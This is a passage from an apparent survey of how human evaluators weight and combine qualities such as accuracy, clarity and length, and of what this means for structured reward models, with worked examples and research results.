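Length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features, but no combination of relative priorities on the sliders detectably predicted how much a person rewarded it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it. The corresponding difference for relevance to the request, the strongest of the features with a slider, was 3.7 points.

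Length may have influenced people partly through the qualities they did name, since participants tended to find longer answers more factual and informative. A person who says she wants factual answers could be telling the truth about what she looks for without realizing that length helps make an answer look factual to her. Her explanations of particular choices would also miss the influence of length. When participants explained why they had preferred an answer, the importance they gave a quality was associated with how well they thought the answer did on that quality (a standardized association of 0.55) but hardly at all with the answer's length (0.045).

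Concrete requests were more informative about length. Participants could comment after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in a quarter of their other conversations, and never asked for longer ones, would weight length about 1.5 points lower than someone who made no such requests. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't merely describing ratings they had already given.

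This evidence comes from optional comments. The search rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, but missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader could identify. The answers came from late-2023 models and had a median length of 57 words. People who find 57 words too few may be less likely to want more when an answer runs to several pages.

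### How much a personal profile helps

Knowing something true about a person's taste doesn't always help predict their next choice. Chen and colleagues' starting model, which used the same weights for everyone, put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. Comments from the person's other conversations produced that gain, as did knowing which models the person tended to like, though the second gain was less certain. None of four ways of using the sliders helped detectably. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

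One reason is that people gave too few ratings. Participants seemed to differ in how much they valued length, and the differences persisted across conversations. But with a median of six conversations each, the estimates for individuals were almost all noise. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from two halves of the conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Morris and colleagues needed 100 choices to measure nine weights for each person, and few users will give a company that many comparisons.

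Stated priorities are therefore most attractive when fitted weights aren't available, as with a new user. The PRISM results suggest that a developer should expect little from stated priorities at first, and should compare any personal profile with a good shared model before relying on it. A user who wants something unusual might still benefit even if the average across users hardly improves.

### When giving reasons changes the judgment

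Asking people for their reasons can also change their judgments. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted strawberry jams and rated how much they liked them. Some first analyzed why they felt as they did. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for students who hadn't analyzed their reasons, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from a book by Newell and Shanks.

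Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that looking for reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are easy to think of but not the best to use, and they then base their judgment on those. A taster who can find words for a jam's chunkiness may give chunkiness more weight than it had in her first reaction.

Their second study, in which 243 students chose between college courses, is closer to the design of a structured reward model. Some students analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that rating many attributes made the courses look more alike, since nearly every course is good in some ways and bad in others.

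Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for jam, because students may like different jams. Newell and Shanks raise other doubts. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have been working from fading memories. In an early version, people who gave reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more, but that group had only five people. The students' ratings also closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they knew what they were basing their ratings on, or because they wanted to look consistent.

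The study of courses extended the finding to another kind of choice, but the same researchers ran it. Later experiments tested the bolder idea that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. Many researchers failed to reproduce that effect, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no benefit from distraction. Those experiments didn't ask anyone to write down reasons, so they don't show whether writing them down changes what people prefer. Some of them do support stated weights, because most participants chose the option that came out best when researchers added up the participants' own importance ratings, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once.

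Thinking about reasons can change a judgment without making it worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) allow that the resulting attitudes may be better informed and less impulsive, though they suspect that people often choose well without being asked to analyze their reasons. The hurried annotator who liked heat-pump answer B because it read well might check the facts if she looked for reasons. With a condolence note, she might instead count the pieces of advice because warmth is harder to explain.

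Keswani and colleagues recommended collecting reasons as well as choices, and the order of the two matters. If annotators give the verdict first, the request for reasons can't change that verdict but may affect how they judge the next pair. If they give reasons first, the developer gets a more deliberate verdict, which may not match how users react to an answer they read once.

### What to ask, and how to use the answer

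Designers can ask people directly about visible features, such as length or formatting, preferably after people have read a few answers. Asking "Would you have liked this to be shorter?" is a better way to learn how much weight people give to length than using a slider for helpfulness. In PRISM, even unprompted comments contained some of this information, and direct questions would also get it from the many people who never mention these features.

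When users state broad priorities, attribute scores should reflect how people perceive the attribute. If a user says creativity matters to her, a score trained on people's ratings of creativity matches that statement better than a measure of varied vocabulary does.

Accuracy is different, because people who ask for accurate answers want them to be true, not just seem true. Combining people's stated priority on accuracy with a fact-checker would probably predict their ratings less well than a score trained on their impressions of accuracy. But it would serve normative fidelity better, because few people would defend preferring a false answer for its length once they knew it was false.

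Even when a developer has enough judgments to fit weights, annotators can help check the weights. Following Reilly and Doherty, the developer could show each annotator several sets of weights, with the answers each set would rank highest, and ask which is closest to her own policy. If she rejects her fitted weights, either the formula describes her judgments poorly or she has been rewarding something she doesn't approve of. Showing her a few of her past choices should help the developer tell which.

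## Is a weighted sum the right way to combine the scores?

Most structured reward models compute a weighted sum of attribute scores, and so do most statistical methods for estimating people's weights. If people combine the attributes in some other way, better weights won't help much. For example, an annotator who rejects the weights fitted to her judgments may not be adding scores at all, in which case no set of weights will describe how she judges.

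### Rules that allow trade-offs and rules that don't

A weighted sum is compensatory, so enough clarity can make up for poor accuracy, which non-compensatory rules don't allow. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for each attribute and rejects any answer that misses one. A lexicographic rule compares answers on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if they tie. Take-the-best applies the same idea to predictions, starting with the most predictive cue and stopping at the first one that separates the options.

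Tallying counts the attributes on which each answer is better, ignoring their importance and the size of the differences. It is compensatory because two minor advantages outweigh a major one.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) considers two more formulas, both from economics. The Leontief rule takes the lowest weighted score as the overall score, so only improving the weakest attribute helps. The Cobb–Douglas rule raises each score to a power and multiplies the results, so extra clarity adds more to the overall score of an accurate answer than to that of an inaccurate one.

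The table applies these rules to the heat-pump answers. Answer A scores 9 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 4 for brevity, and answer B scores 6, 8 and 8.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 7.2 | 6.8 | A |
| Lexicographic, accuracy first | 9 | 6 | A |
| Tallying | Better on 1 | Better on 2 | B |
| Conjunctive, at least 5 on each | Fails on brevity | Passes | B |
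| Leontief, equal weights | 4 | 6 | B |
| Cobb–Douglas (powers 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 6.80 | 6.73 | A |

The conjunctive result depends on the minimums. If the only requirement were at least 7 for accuracy, A would pass and B would fail.

Multiplying the scores also fixes an odd result of the weighted sum, which ranks a completely wrong answer with perfect clarity and brevity above a half-right answer that scores 2 on both. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule, the wrong answer scores 0 and the half-right one scores 3.5.

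A weighted sum can reproduce some of these rules. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights in the ratio 121 to 11 to 1 give the same rankings as the lexicographic rule, because one point of accuracy then outweighs ten points on both other attributes together. But no weighted sum can reproduce a conjunctive rule. Suppose the rule requires at least 5 on each of two attributes. An answer scoring 5 and 5 passes, while answers scoring 10 and 4 or 4 and 10 fail. The two failing answers average 7 on each attribute, so any weighted sum must rank at least one of them above the answer that passes.

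### Why equal weights often do well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for not worrying too much about weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a weighted sum "proper" if a procedure such as regression chooses the weights that best predict an outcome, and "improper" if they come from a cruder method, such as making them all equal. Even improper sums predicted outcomes better than experts did, and in the abstract Dawes called equal weights "quite robust" for such predictions.

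One of Dawes's examples subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples. Harford advises asking couples how happy they are before they count, because one woman decided to file for divorce after counting both.

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, a talk on the same subject, Dawes reported that weights chosen at random also beat human judges, provided each weight had the right sign. They even beat formulas fitted to the judges' own verdicts.

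Weights matter so little in these cases partly because attributes tend to go together. Let $w$ and $v$ be two lists of weights, and let $R$ be the table of correlations between the attributes, each standardized to have the same spread. The correlation between the two weighted sums is

$$\frac{w^\top R\, v}{\sqrt{(w^\top R\, w)(v^\top R\, v)}}$$

For example, one list might give three attributes weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while the other gives each a weight of one third. If every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 0.667, the two terms under the root are 0.72 and 0.667, and the weighted sums have a correlation of 0.96. The table gives the result for other correlations. It also shows how often the two sums would rank a random pair of answers differently, assuming that the attributes are normally distributed.

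| Correlation between attributes | Correlation between the two sums | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 16% |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 25% |

The choice of weights matters more when the attributes conflict, as they do in the heat-pump answers, where the more accurate answer is also longer and less clear. Two sets of scores with a correlation of 0.96 still disagree about which answer is better in about one comparison in eleven, which matters because reward models learn from comparisons.

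Equal weights also have an advantage when data are scarce. Collins explains this in *Model complexity* as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, because the best weights are rarely equal, but they don't change from one sample to the next. Regression weights can be closer to the best weights on average, but in a small sample they partly fit noise. This argument applies to a designer who has only a few dozen ratings from each user, but it is much weaker for a model like ArmoRM, which learns from large collections of comparisons.

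Dawes's results also depend on choosing the right attributes and coding them so that more is always better. Accuracy meets this condition, but length doesn't, because an answer can be too short or too long. A designer would have to score how close an answer comes to the right length. With equal weighting, the designer also still has to decide how many attributes to list, because splitting accuracy into several items raises its share of the total.

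### How conference reviewers combine their scores

Kitch and Shah studied 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. These scores let researchers examine how the overall rating depends on the three criteria without assuming a weighted sum.

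Kitch and Shah assume only that the function combining the scores is isotonic, meaning that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. Such a function can take the minimum of the scores, multiply them, or give diminishing returns to higher scores. With three criteria and four levels each, the function is a list of 64 ratings, one for each combination of scores, that satisfies this constraint.

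A function this flexible can fit noise when data are scarce, so the method pulls it towards a weighted sum. It looks for an isotonic function $f$ and a linear function $g$ (a weighted sum plus a constant) that together minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_j$ holds the criterion scores in review $j$, $y_j$ is the overall rating, and $X$ is the set of score combinations that occur in the data. The first term penalizes errors in predicting the ratings, and the second penalizes departures from the linear function. The function $f$ can be any isotonic function when $\lambda$ is zero and must be linear when $\lambda$ is infinite.

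The method sets $\lambda$ by fitting the function to three quarters of the data with each of 20 values and keeping the value that best predicts the remaining quarter. It then refits the function to all the data with that value. If people do use a weighted sum, the method should lose little accuracy, because it can use a large $\lambda$.

For the ICLR reviews it selected zero, and the linear function predicted the held-out ratings worst of all. The effect of one criterion depended on the scores for the others. One more point on a criterion such as presentation raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4.

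Reviewers may have felt that one serious flaw limits how good a paper can be. Another possible explanation is that a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has little reason to distinguish between a 2 and a 4. Because reviewers gave all the scores themselves, a halo effect may also have shaped the criterion scores. The function doesn't show which scores reviewers settled on first.

Overall ratings in Tripadvisor hotel reviews also departed from a weighted sum. When the other criteria had three stars, raising service from one star to two made a clear difference to the overall rating, but raising it from four to five made almost none. As with the papers, we would expect this pattern if one weak criterion limits the overall judgment.

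For hotel reviews from 2019, the average squared error in predicting the overall rating was 0.245 with the linear function and 0.217 with the more flexible one. At least 0.204 of each came from differences that no isotonic function of the criteria could explain, such as two guests giving identical scores on every criterion but different overall ratings. The flexible function removed 69% of the error that a better formula could remove, but only 12% of the total. Kitch and Shah suspect that a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting noisy ratings, but not for learning what people value.

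A weighted sum can also mislead a designer about how much each criterion matters. Suppose a reviewer accepts a paper only if it is both sound and novel, so the two criteria are equally important. She sees 10 papers that are both, 30 that are only sound and 10 that are only novel. The weighted sum that best fits her decisions gives soundness a weight of 0.14 and novelty a weight of 0.43. Novelty seems three times as important only because she saw more papers that were only sound than papers that were only novel. Fitted weights can therefore differ from the weights a person reports, even when her report is accurate.

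AI judges that score each criterion and then give an overall rating have to combine the scores. Kitch and Shah compared how people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did this for papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Given the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's typical overall rating differed from people's by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama's by about 2.3 points. A judge could therefore give the same score as people on every criterion and still give a different overall rating.

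### Equal weights or importance weights in rubrics

A designer usually can't fit such a function to a rubric because each question has its own criteria, so the weights have to come from something other than past ratings of the same criteria.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue against equal weights in *Not All Criteria Matter*, using examples like the following. A rubric for a question about the capital of France has one criterion each for the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. An answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing beats one that only names Paris, by two criteria to one.

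Their method asks a language model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. If not, the two should get equal weights. These ratios form a matrix $A$, and the weights $w$ are the solution of

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. When all the ratios are consistent, this gives exactly the weights they imply. When they aren't, it gives a compromise. If the inconsistency is large, the method asks the model to reconsider and keeps the new answers if they are more consistent.

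In the Paris example, suppose the model rates correctness as more important than either of the other two criteria, and rates those two as equally important. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$, the answers tie. If the rubric had four minor criteria, all met only by the wrong answer, that answer would win again even with $\alpha = 3$. Importance weights make this kind of error less likely, but enough minor criteria can still outweigh an essential one in a weighted sum.

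Yang and colleagues tested several sources of weights on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts throughout. The table shows how often the weighted sum picked the preferred answer, averaged across the benchmarks.

| Source of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Numbers assigned directly by a language model | 73.2% |
| Importance labels, as in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics | 74.5% |
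| Lower weights for overlapping criteria | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons of criteria | 75.7% |

Pairwise comparisons beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated their method's results, though values of 2 or more gave similar results. Rough labels such as "essential" and "optional" produced more than half of the average gain.

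Fan and colleagues found no such benefit. They compared equal weights, a dataset's official importance weights, and weights learned by a small network, each with two judges and five ways of converting the judge's scores. Compared with equal weights, the official weights ranked fewer groups of answers entirely correctly in four of the ten cases, more in four, and the same number in two. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine.

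The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define the right ranking differently. Yang and colleagues based it on recorded preferences between answers. Fan and colleagues based it on the number of criteria each answer met, which treats every criterion as equally important. Giving an essential criterion more weight can help match that second ranking only if it happens to offset an error in the judge's scores.

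One source of error is reward gain imbalance. Criteria with larger gains, on which the judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply, count for more than their weights suggest. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. $G_{ij}$ is the effect of unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ is the remaining noise in the judge's scores.

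Suppose three criteria have gains of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. One answer meets the last two criteria, and another meets only the first. The answer that meets two should win, and $B_{ij}$ is 0.17 in its favor. But $G_{ij}$ is −0.27, so without noise that answer loses by 0.10.

Unequal gains can also help when the better answer meets the criteria with the largest gains. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, Fan and colleagues found that the rewards ordered 99% of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ favored the better answer and 86% when it favored the worse one. The learned weights could adjust for such patterns, which is probably why they helped more than the official weights.

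The researchers' own remedy splits the scores for a question into a low cluster and a high cluster. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, and lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that one. This raised the share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a larger judge raised it to 84.9% without any change to the formula.

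*From Structure to Validity* found little benefit from changing how the formula weighted and grouped the criteria. The study compared more elaborate formulas with a simple one that already weighted criteria by importance scores from 1 to 5, so it didn't test whether importance weights beat equal ones. With one judge, the simple formula picked the preferred answer 73.2% of the time, and the alternatives 72.2 to 72.6%. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% for the simple formula and 71.3 to 73.3% for the alternatives.

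One of these alternatives lowers the weights of overlapping criteria. It gained 1.7 points over equal weights in Yang and colleagues' tests but gave no consistent gain over importance weights here. Both results make sense if rough importance weights provide most of the benefit and further refinement adds little.

### Criteria that depend on one another

A weighted sum can't make one criterion count only when an answer meets another. Suppose a rubric for the heat-pump question has one criterion for giving the right efficiency figure and another for explaining what the figure means. A weighted sum would give an answer credit for a fluent explanation even if the figure were wrong.

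GEAR, the method proposed in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, handles such cases by linking the criteria. Before scoring begins, a language model identifies the links from the question and the rubric. A prerequisite link, which can be weak or strong, means a criterion deserves less credit if the answer fails another one. An activation link means a criterion applies only under some condition. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

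The judge first estimates the probability $p_i$ that an answer meets each criterion. GEAR then adjusts it:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The product covers every criterion $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if the answer fails criterion $j$. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

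Suppose the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.9 and the figure a probability of 0.1, and the link is a strong prerequisite. The explanation's adjusted probability is then 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If the figure's probability is 0.9 instead, the explanation's adjusted probability is about 0.83.

The researchers trained two small language models with different ways of combining the same criterion scores, then tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table shows the average scores.

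| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating uses the same links but gives no credit for a criterion if the answer fails another criterion that it depends on. It did worse than ignoring the links, probably because judges make mistakes. If a judge recognizes a met criterion 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets five essential criteria will pass all five checks only 59% of the time. A non-compensatory rule may therefore describe what people want but still make a poor reward when the scores are noisy.

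GEAR's gain depends on linking the right criteria. On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for a weighted sum and 55.8 when its links were randomly rearranged. But a designer could get about half of the gain with an ordinary weighted sum by writing the conditions into the criteria, for example by changing "explains the efficiency figure" to "gives the right efficiency figure and explains it". When the researchers wrote conditions into the criteria this way, the average score for the two models across the three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

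These gains don't contradict *From Structure to Validity*. That study grouped related criteria and combined their scores level by level, which still gives credit for an explanation when the figure is wrong. It also measured how well the formula picked preferred answers, not how well a model performed after training.

GEAR can only reduce the effect of a criterion. It can't represent alternatives, such as when an answer needs a diagram or a worked example but not both. A rubric that lists the two separately would still penalize a good answer for leaving one out.

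### Describing reviewers or correcting them

Kitch and Shah's function predicts how reviewers as a group turn criterion scores into an overall rating. A conference could also use it to correct individual reviewers. If a reviewer gives a paper a 4 with criterion scores that usually lead to a 6, the conference could treat the paper as a 6. The size of this gap is called commensuration bias. In the ICLR reviews the median gap was about 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews had a gap of more than 3 points.

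To estimate the effect, Kitch and Shah assumed that the conference accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. Replacing every reviewer's rating with the one predicted by the function changed the decision for 16% of papers. Many papers are close to the cutoff, so small differences in ratings change many decisions. If one randomly chosen reviewer of a paper had moved their rating by one level, the decision would have changed for about 30% of papers.

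The ICLR data can't show whether those changes are improvements, because they include no outcome to check them against. When researchers could check experts' predictions against outcomes, the experts' departures from a formula usually had little value. But Kitch and Shah accept that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the function, such as a consideration that the criteria don't cover. They suggest using large departures to decide which reviews need another look.

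A function fitted to a group's ratings may also describe nobody in the group. If half the reviewers judge papers only by soundness and half only by contribution, their average rating is an equally weighted sum of the two scores, even though no reviewer weighed one against the other. Correcting everyone towards that sum would impose a compromise that none of them chose.

Designers of reward models also have to choose between describing annotators' judgments and correcting them. If annotators often prefer a clear medical answer with the wrong dose to a terse one with the right dose, a formula that describes their judgments has to let clarity make up for the wrong dose. Designers could instead give any answer with the wrong dose a very low score, but testing that formula against the annotators' original choices would count every such correction as a mistake.

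## Does imitating the stages of human judgment make a reward model more faithful?

A formula can predict or correct people's verdicts without following the steps people take to reach them. Some researchers want the steps to match too. The argument for this is strongest when a model will be used on cases unlike those it learned from. Models that fit the same past choices can disagree about new ones, and a model that follows the steps people take has the best chance of getting the new ones right.

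The other argument is about trust. People can check a kidney allocation model only by looking at how it decides, because no later outcome shows who should have received a donated kidney. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant in an interview study who worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might set different priorities.

### Edit the features, then add them up

Cousins and colleagues describe the choice between two patients as having two stages. The person first edits each feature by ignoring, simplifying or rescaling it. For example, someone might reduce the number of dependents to "none" or "some", or give a second extra decade of life less weight than the first. The person then combines the edited features and compares the patients. The model learns the editing rules from a person's choices, while the researchers fix the combining rule in advance.

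They derive this form from four conditions, or axioms, on the probability that a person picks one option over another:

- The order of presentation makes no difference. Someone who picks A over B 70% of the time picks B over A 30% of the time.
- The probability of picking A over C depends only on the probabilities for A over B and B over C, and it changes smoothly with them.
- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option exists that would produce that probability.
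- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

The second condition does much of the work. Suppose we chain comparisons together, from A to B to C to D. The result can't depend on which links we combine first. A 50% link changes nothing, and a link followed by its reverse cancels out. Addition has the same properties. The theorem shows that there is an S-shaped curve $\sigma$, called a sigmoid, that links probabilities to numbers that add:

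$$\sigma^{-1}(P(A \succ C)) = \sigma^{-1}(P(A \succ B)) + \sigma^{-1}(P(B \succ C))$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, so A beats C 88% of the time. If we pick one patient as a reference point, every other patient's score is their gap from that patient, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores.

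The fourth condition splits the score into one part per feature. If an extra dependent raises a patient's score by 0.5 and an extra decade of life raises it by 0.8, both together raise it by 1.3. The result is an additive model inside a sigmoid:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \bigl[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$, and $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature. If every $h_i$ is linear and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the model is Bradley–Terry with a weighted sum of the features. A looser version of the fourth condition lets one feature change how the person edits the others, so extra years of life can count differently for patients with and without dependents.

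Together, the first three conditions proposed by Cousins and colleagues imply that every option has a single hidden score, which is the same assumption the Bradley–Terry formula makes. Cousins and colleagues call their conditions weaker than the classical ones, and this is true of each condition individually.

They tested the model on two sets of real choices, fitting it separately to each person. The first set came from 15 people who made about 383 choices each, and the second from 40 people who made about 330 each. They also simulated five deciders who followed rules people had described in interviews. The table shows the share of held-out choices each model predicted correctly.

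| Model | Real choices, first study | Real choices, second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the raw features | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Generic additive model with curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On the real choices, the two-stage model matched logistic regression in one study and scored one point higher in the other. The standard deviations were about five points, so that lead means little. The editing rules also had little room to help on the real data, because most features took only three values, such as 0, 1 or 2 dependents, and a straight line can't be far off with so few values.

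The gain was clearer on the simulated deciders. One of them gave a patient one point for having any dependents and a second point for having waited more than six years, and the model recovered both thresholds. But a generic additive model, which has no human shortcuts built in, got most of the same gain by allowing each feature to have a nonlinear effect. And because the simulated deciders followed the rules by design, their results show that the model can find such rules when someone uses them, but not how many people use them.

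The model can also produce a readable description of how a real person chooses. In its description of one participant, extra decades of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents, and a first dependent mattered much more than a second. The model predicted 78% of this participant's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression. The description is plausible, but Cousins and colleagues didn't check it with the participant, and they say the readability of their models still needs testing on users.

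### Finding the attributes in ordinary text

The kidney studies gave people a list of features. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, had to extract the attributes from prose, as a reward model does. They collected Reddit posts in which people asked for advice about a choice between two options. A language model listed three benefits and three costs of each option, and they measured how closely these matched 207 attributes from the psychological literature, such as money, tradition and safety.

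Participants then read eight dilemmas that mostly set closeness to family against financial prudence, and rated how strongly they preferred one option. A weighted sum of the extracted attributes, fitted to each participant, accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in that person's ratings. A model that used the text of the posts without extracting attributes accounted for 14%, as did one that used random numbers as attributes. The random numbers reached 14% because a flexible model can fit eight ratings partly by chance. A second experiment, about marriage and money, gave nearly the same result.

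Extracting attributes clearly helped when there were only eight ratings per person. The competing models had different inputs but combined them in the same way, so the comparison is stronger evidence for using attributes than for the idea that people add them up.

In two further experiments, participants listed their thoughts as they considered a dilemma, then marked each thought as a drawback or benefit of one of the options. The balance of these thoughts accounted for 42% of the variation in preferences in one experiment and 32% in the other. The staged account predicts this link, but so does the opposite account, since a person who already leans towards moving back home will find it easier to think of reasons for doing so.

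### Training on people's reasons

Annotators sometimes explain their verdicts, and developers can train a reward model to give the same explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to break annotators' explanations into separate points. A reward model then had to list its reasons before naming the better answer, and another model matched those reasons one to one with the annotator's points. They call the average share of points matched "rationale consistency".

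In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. The annotator preferred answer B, partly because answer A broke the limit and never mentioned the app's name. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also picked B. The larger model, o3, identified both faults and matched three of the annotator's four points. The smaller o3-mini credited B for its emoji and its heading, which promised ads of under 100 characters, but it never checked the length and matched none of the annotator's points. Of the 19 models tested, even the best matched only about 40% of annotators' points.

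They then trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen family with the signal

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is higher if the model finds more of the annotator's points and lists them early. Suppose the annotator made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The first match earns 1, because every reason so far has matched. The second earns 2/3, because two of the first three have. Dividing the sum by four gives 0.42. If the matches had come first and second, the score would have been 0.50. A wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons are.

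| | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks, smaller model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks, larger model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Share of annotators' points matched (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing score of a chatbot trained with the reward model | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| The same chatbot's score on hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

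Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons less like the annotators'. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training on both verdicts and reasons reduced that share almost to zero. Training on reasons alone also failed, because the model's verdicts began to contradict its reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who had found that AI judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, tried a similar remedy. They gave a reward model a bonus when its verdict was right and the main points of its critique matched a human's. The bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. They then trained one chatbot with this reward model and another with a verdict-only reward model. Four AI judges preferred the first chatbot's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest tied.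 The first chatbot also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

These are the best practical results for imitation, but a simpler explanation is that an annotator's reasons contain more information than a verdict. A reward model can learn to check length from a comment that the ads are too long, even if the annotator picked B on instinct and noticed the length afterwards. Training on reasons may therefore work because the reasons describe the answers accurately, whether or not they explain the annotator's choice. Much of the gain came on benchmarks that test knowledge, reasoning, math and code, where knowing what to check is especially useful.

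### Different processes can give the same choices

Hoffman's warning that a weighted sum may predict a judge without describing the judge applies to all of these results. The heat-pump answers show how easily two processes can coincide. One annotator might total each answer and compare the totals, getting 7.2 − 6.8 = 0.4 in favor of A. Another might compare the answers on one attribute at a time and add up the weighted gaps. A leads by 3 on accuracy and trails by 3 on clarity and 4 on brevity, so she gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 4, which is also 0.4. In general,

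$$\sum_k w_k a_k - \sum_k w_k b_k = \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)$$

so no collection of choices, however large, can tell these two annotators apart if neither makes errors.

Cousins and colleagues' theorem also covers the case where the order of presentation makes no difference and all the options can be listed. Any pattern of choices then fits a two-stage model that gives each option a number and uses only the difference between the numbers. Their proof gives each option a different power of 2, so rock, paper and scissors could be 2, 4 and 8. The difference is 2 for paper against rock, 4 for scissors against paper, and 6 for scissors against rock. Because each pair has a different difference, the second stage can look up the winner, which is paper for 2, scissors for 4 and rock for 6. The model reproduces the game perfectly, although nobody would say that rock, paper and scissors have values of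 2, 4 and 8.

The stronger conditions rule out tricks like this one, but they still concern only choices, not the steps behind them. Another simulated decider looks first at whether each patient has dependents and uses other features only to break ties. The two-stage model predicted its choices better than logistic regression did, even though this decider never adds anything up. Similarly, the weighted sums fitted to AI judges in *JudgeProfile* may predict their judgments without describing how the judges reach them.

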